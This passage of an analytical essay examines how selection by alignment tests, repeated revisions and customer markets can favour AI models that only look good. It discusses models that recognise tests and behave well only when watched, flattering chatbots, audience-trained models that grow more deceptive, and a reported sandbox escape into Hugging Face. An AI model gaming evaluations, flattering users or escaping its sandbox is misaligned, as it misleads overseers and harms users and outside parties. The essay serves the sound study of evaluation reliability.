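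Rejecting a model after a bad result is a safer use of an alignment test than picking the top scorer. In the invented case, a candidate that scores −1 has only a 2% chance of being one that recognises the test. A model that behaves well only for the test is unlikely to score low, so the developer can mostly trust a low score. The exception is a model that misbehaves because it knows the situation isn't real, and rejecting that model by mistake causes a delay. OpenAI's decision also shows that its tests can still catch a highly capable model, but not how many of the models that passed had recognised the tests.

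Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model. If OpenAI finds and removes the cause, the next version's better score will reflect a real improvement. But a developer could also keep revising a model until some version happens to pass, which is a form of selection even if the developer never compares two versions side by side.

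The invented case illustrates the risk. Suppose each revision is a fresh draw from the same mixture of candidates, and the firm releases the first version that scores above a pass mark.

| Pass mark | Share of versions that pass | Average number of versions tested | Chance that the released version recognises the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 1.9 | 16% |
| 1 | 19% | 5.2 | 26% |
| 2 | 3.5% to 4% | 28 | 44% |
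| 3 | 0.3% to 0.4% | 287 | 65% |

With a pass mark of 2, the firm tests 28 versions on average, and the risk is slightly higher than if it had picked the best of 30. The public would see a series of rejected models and then one that passed, and might take the rejections as a sign of high standards.

Developers study a model's failures and train it to avoid them, so real revisions aren't fresh draws. This training might make more versions sound, or it might teach more of them to recognise the test. If it raised the share that recognise the test from 10% to 30%, the risk at a pass mark of 2 would rise from 44% to 75%. The developer can't tell from the score which has happened, because a sound revision and one that has learned to recognise the test would both score better than the model they replaced.

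### Tests kept aside

A second test that played no part in the choice corrects for luck, as it did in the half-luck audit. The developer must also keep that test out of training and revisions. It helps less with other errors if both tests share them.

LMArena plans a check of this kind for developers that test more than 10 variants in parallel before a release. It will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. The new votes will come from the same kind of voter, so any preference they have for a confident tone will still raise the model's score.

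The same limitation can make a second alignment test falsely reassuring. In the invented case, the best of 64 candidates has a 48% chance of being the kind that recognises the test. Suppose the firm gives it a second test of the same kind, with new questions and a pass mark of 0. A sound candidate passes half the time and one that recognises the test passes 84% of the time, so 61% of the winners that pass are the kind that recognises the test. A firm that knew about the two kinds of candidate would therefore be more suspicious of a winner after it passed.

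Now suppose these candidates can't recognise the check, perhaps because it uses records of real work, and they score 1 point lower on it than sound candidates. Only 16% of them pass, and their share of the winners that pass falls to 23%. The check needs to catch a different kind of error from the first test, as the expert testers' impressions did for GPT-4o, but it doesn't need to be longer or more precise.

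A check also becomes less reliable when developers can keep retrying it. Suppose a bad version of a model has a 5% chance of passing. If the firm revises the model after each failure but every version is bad, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. This assumes that the firm learns nothing from the failures except that they happened. If the developers see which questions the model failed and train on similar ones, the check becomes another training target. OpenAI's new rule has the same problem. If testers' doubts can block a launch, and developers revise the model until the testers have no doubts left, the testers' approval has become the proxy.

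Strong selection can still be safe if the result is soundly checked. For each model, Li and colleagues searched a list of 20 questions for the set of up to five that best revealed test recognition. They compared 21,699 possible sets, or about 14 bits of selection, on a fifth of the transcripts. The best set was bound to look somewhat better than it was, so for four of the models they also tested the chosen questions on transcripts not used in the search. The results still beat the average of randomly chosen sets. The transcripts were correctly labelled, and questions can't try to score well. A firm choosing among AI models can't count on having correct labels or on the models not gaming the test, so it has more reason to use its final check sparingly.

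## What selection by customers and markets adds

After developers release their models, customers choose among them. The proxy is now customer approval, shown in subscriptions, renewals and ratings, while the goal is still how well a model serves people over time. Whether competition favours good models or models that only look good depends largely on which mistakes customers share and how many times they choose.

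### The case for trusting the market

Only a few companies make leading models. If all customers settled on one of five, their choice would apply log2(5), or about 2.3, bits of selection. A fault that affects one model in 1,000 has a 0.5% chance of appearing among the five. The 2.3 bits understate the total selection if each company has already picked its model from many private variants, but the selection added by customers is still mild.

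Customers also have experience that no audit provides, because they try a model on their own work and often find out later whether its advice was any good. Someone who asks 200 questions a month has an 87% chance of encountering a fault that affects one answer in 100.

Markets help mainly by combining the impressions of many customers. Suppose model quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a single customer's impression has a standard deviation of 3. One customer is then a poor judge. But if the errors are independent, the error in the average impression of m customers has a standard deviation of only 3/√m, which is 0.03 for 10,000 customers, so the market would pick the best model almost every time.

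### Errors that customers share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one customer to the next. It would not remove a shared liking for a confident tone, either among customers or in the votes on Chatbot Arena. The table shows the expected quality of the most popular of five models when the example also includes a shared error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Customers who contribute | Winner's quality, private errors only | Winner's quality, private and shared errors |
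|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 0.82 |

In the right-hand column, adding customers beyond about 100 hardly helps. Competition is still useful there, because the error customers share is unrelated to quality. Competition does harm only if the traits that please customers tend to come with lower quality, strongly enough to outweigh the appeal of quality itself. Suppose each extra point of quality makes a model correct its users more often, which lowers its appeal by 1.5 points. Approval then falls as quality rises, and the market picks the worst model.

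This gets more likely as rivals become equally capable, because small differences in charm then decide which one customers choose. Mint's *AI market rivalry is intensifying to threaten software services* argues that rival models are becoming equally good at core skills.

Some faults don't affect approval. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). A fault that seriously harmed one user in a million each week would harm 900 people a week. If all of them cancelled, the company would lose 0.0001% of its users each week, too few for any competitor to notice.

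Other faults harm people who aren't customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face, another company, which hosts AI models. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees were unaware of this for several days. Customers couldn't have reacted to the fault before OpenAI's own staff knew of it.

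Customers don't choose a product for a fault that nobody sees, but they may choose it for a trait that comes with the fault. For example, customers who reward persistence in agents could also spread the overreach that came with persistence in GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Small advantages over many rounds

Customers choose again every time a subscription comes up for renewal. Suppose there are two types of model, one flattering and one plain-spoken, and in each round they keep shares r₁ and r₂ of their customers. Newcomers replace those who leave, and each newcomer copies a randomly chosen remaining customer. If the flattering type has a share p of the market, its share p′ after one round satisfies

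p′/(1 − p′) = (r₁/r₂) · p/(1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds by the ratio of the retention rates, just as a test score multiplies them by a likelihood ratio. If the flattering type keeps 88% of its customers and the plain-spoken type keeps 80%, the ratio is 1.1. Starting from 10%, the flattering type has 10.9% of the market after one round, 22% after 10, half after about 23 and 90% after 46. With monthly renewals, it reaches half in just under two years.

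| Advantage in retention | Rounds to go from 10% to half the market |
|---|---|
| 1% | 221 |
| 2% | 111 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 10% | 23 |
| 20% | 12 |

Selection is weak in each round. The first round moves less than 1% of the market, and a developer who compared the two types for a month might see no cause for concern. But 23 rounds have about the same effect as drawing six or seven models at random and picking a flattering one whenever the draw includes one. A slight bias in customers' judgement can therefore have as much effect over many rounds as a strong bias has in a single choice, provided it always favours the same type. Biases that change direction from month to month would mostly cancel out.

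The formula also depends on where departing customers go. If everyone who leaves one type switches to the other, the flattering type passes half the market after four rounds but never gets above 62.5%, because some of its customers keep leaving for the plain-spoken type. Dissatisfied customers therefore protect variety when they look for something different, but not when they follow the crowd.

So far the models have stayed the same. Real developers watch which models gain customers and change their own to raise the proxy, which brings in causal and adversarial Goodhart. Suppose that after each round, developers serving 2% of the plain-spoken models' customers make their models flattering. The flattering type then reaches half the market after 13 rounds instead of 23. Some of its new customers got a flattering model without choosing one, because their developer changed the model they were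 already using.

### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a developer trains a model on an audience's choices, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

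GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, each of whom read two messages, commented on them and picked one. Under the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. Under the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the new messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

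| Task and type of harm | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's harmful messages, before and after | Llama's win rate | Llama's harmful messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections, populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7%, 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media, disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
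| Social media, unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 1.6%, 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The individual changes are less impressive than the percentages in the abstract suggest. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, but from a very low base. If each rate comes from 1,024 independent messages, this is the only increase in the table clearly larger than chance would produce. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Under the simpler method, Llama's win rate rose by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7%.

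It is also unclear how much of the harm the audience's preferences caused. Under the simpler method, the fine-tuned Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.08% of contests against the original model's, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. If deception won customers over, the fine-tuned model should have won more often. Fine-tuning a model on its own messages might make it less careful regardless of which messages are chosen. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would separate the two explanations.

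El and Zou compared the simulated audience with real people in only one case, and the results were similar. People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), and the simulated audience preferred it in 55.9%.

These results all concern training. The audience only chose between two messages, which is one bit of selection, and the training then changed how the model writes everything. The results support the worry about rivals that adapt to the score, but they don't show whether customers choosing among finished models would favour the deceptive ones.

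### Whether users prefer flattery

Several experiments come closer to selection, because people compare finished chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those who got a sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also became more convinced they had been right and less willing to make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in the version published in *Science*, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and concluded that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

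The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, though. In the live conversations, the other chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would go back to an adviser that condemned them whatever they had done, so users' preference for the flattering chatbot may have little to do with a taste for flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly about personal matters with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected if all three were equally appealing. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk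 to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

This is the clearest evidence that users select for flattery, at least when they want personal advice. The choice had a drawback that a short trial wouldn't reveal. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

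Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite for other kinds of decisions. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before most of these decisions, they talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, either as normal or instructed to be more sycophantic. They then said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. Some of them got what they asked for, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

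About 65% of participants wanted the same chatbot again. Extra flattery lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, a borderline significant difference, and participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. If these answers are treated as retention rates, retention with extra flattery was about 0.98 times retention without it, and retention for GPT-5.2 was about 1.09 times that for GPT-4o. At those rates, customers would have replaced the old model with the new one several times faster than they moved away from flattery.

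The two results may be compatible. Even the ordinary chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations they raised supporting what the participant was already inclined to do. Users may want about as much flattery as current models provide and no more. Naveed and Fain (2026) found this pattern in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, where about 200 people discussed policy questions with differently instructed versions of GPT-5.4-mini and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated an "objective" version as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but didn't rate two extra-flattering versions any higher.

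Naveed and Fain also tested the same versions with a simulated user who keeps arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. Yet people who talked to the most flattering version did not like it significantly less than people liked the ordinary one, though with about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could have missed a moderate difference. Even so, a model that gives up nearly every correct answer under pressure seems to lose little approval for it, probably because the tasks gave people no chance to discover the fault.

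Users may penalise flattery only when they recognise it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's intention to use a chatbot was unrelated to how sycophantic they found it overall, but it was lower for chatbots that seemed obsequious and higher for those that seemed excited. Cheng and Lee's participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the other chatbot. If users penalise only the flattery they recognise, competition would remove crude flattery and keep flattery that users mistake for good judgement.

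Training on ratings can also make models flatter users, as it did in the GPT-4o update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three human preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Training on such data would put some pressure on models to agree, though much of it may be harmless.

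Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model offered more support than opposition, but they found no significant rise in support since 2024. If customers were steadily making models more flattering, newer models should flatter more. Either customers don't have this effect, or models had already reached the level of flattery customers like. Ordinary chatbots still made participants' answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, so the present level of flattery doesn't make their advice useless.

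### Customers after the 2026 incidents

Business customers change suppliers quickly. Ramp, which manages business spending, tracks how many US firms on its platform pay for each developer's models. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between models minimal.

| Month in 2026 | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
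| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |

The January figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), the April figures from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), and the August figures and the changes since July from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Between January and April, the ratio of Anthropic's share to OpenAI's grew by about 25% a month, much faster than in the invented example. It hardly changed after April.

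OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack in July, and by September both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed further incidents involving their agents. The August figures show no sign that customers left either company, though growth nearly stopped. OpenAI gained 0.09 points in August, after gaining about 2.5 a month from April to July, and Anthropic's monthly gain fell from about 3 points to 0.34. But growth in AI adoption slowed generally, and Ramp doesn't mention the incidents in its analysis.

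Median spending among the top 1% of firms also fell, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee per month. Ramp suggests summer holidays, price cuts and a shift to cheaper models as explanations. Any of these could hide a small reaction to the incidents or be mistaken for one.

These figures are only a rough guide to this question. A firm that moves most of its work elsewhere but keeps one subscription still counts as a customer, and a new customer can offset one that left in protest. If the incidents made customers equally wary of both companies, the ratio between them wouldn't change. The August figures are also too early to show any effect of the September disclosures.

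After OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon earlier in the year, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295%, according to Alberto in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. He calculates that even if 10 million people left, they would be about 1% of ChatGPT's users and would cost OpenAI well under 1% of its target revenue, since most of them would be free users. The uninstalls show that customers can punish a company quickly, but not that they can detect a bad product, because they were reacting to a publicised decision rather than a fault in the model.

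### Data that would settle it

Total market share can't show why customers stay. A developer could test whether flattery is a reason by randomly assigning new subscribers to two versions of the same model that differ only in how much they flatter users, and following the subscribers for six months. Detecting a difference in monthly retention between 80% and 80.8%, a relative advantage of 1%, would take about 39,000 people in each group, which is a small number for a large company. Independent experts would judge a sample of the advice from both versions without knowing which version produced it.

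If a flattering version of a model kept more customers while giving worse advice, competition would select against quality. If it kept no more customers, the flattery in current models would have to come mainly from training, and developers could reduce it without losing business.

Testing how the market responds to faults would require weekly data on cancellations and spending for each developer, before and after every disclosure, with customers who use agents counted separately from those who only chat. A sharp rise in cancellations among agent users after a disclosure would show that customers punish a fault once they hear of it. The figures from before the disclosures matter more. If models later found to be faulty had been losing customers all along, customers would have been reacting to something that the developers' tests had missed. If those models had been gaining customers, customers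 would have been rewarding the fault, or something that came with it, until the harm became public.
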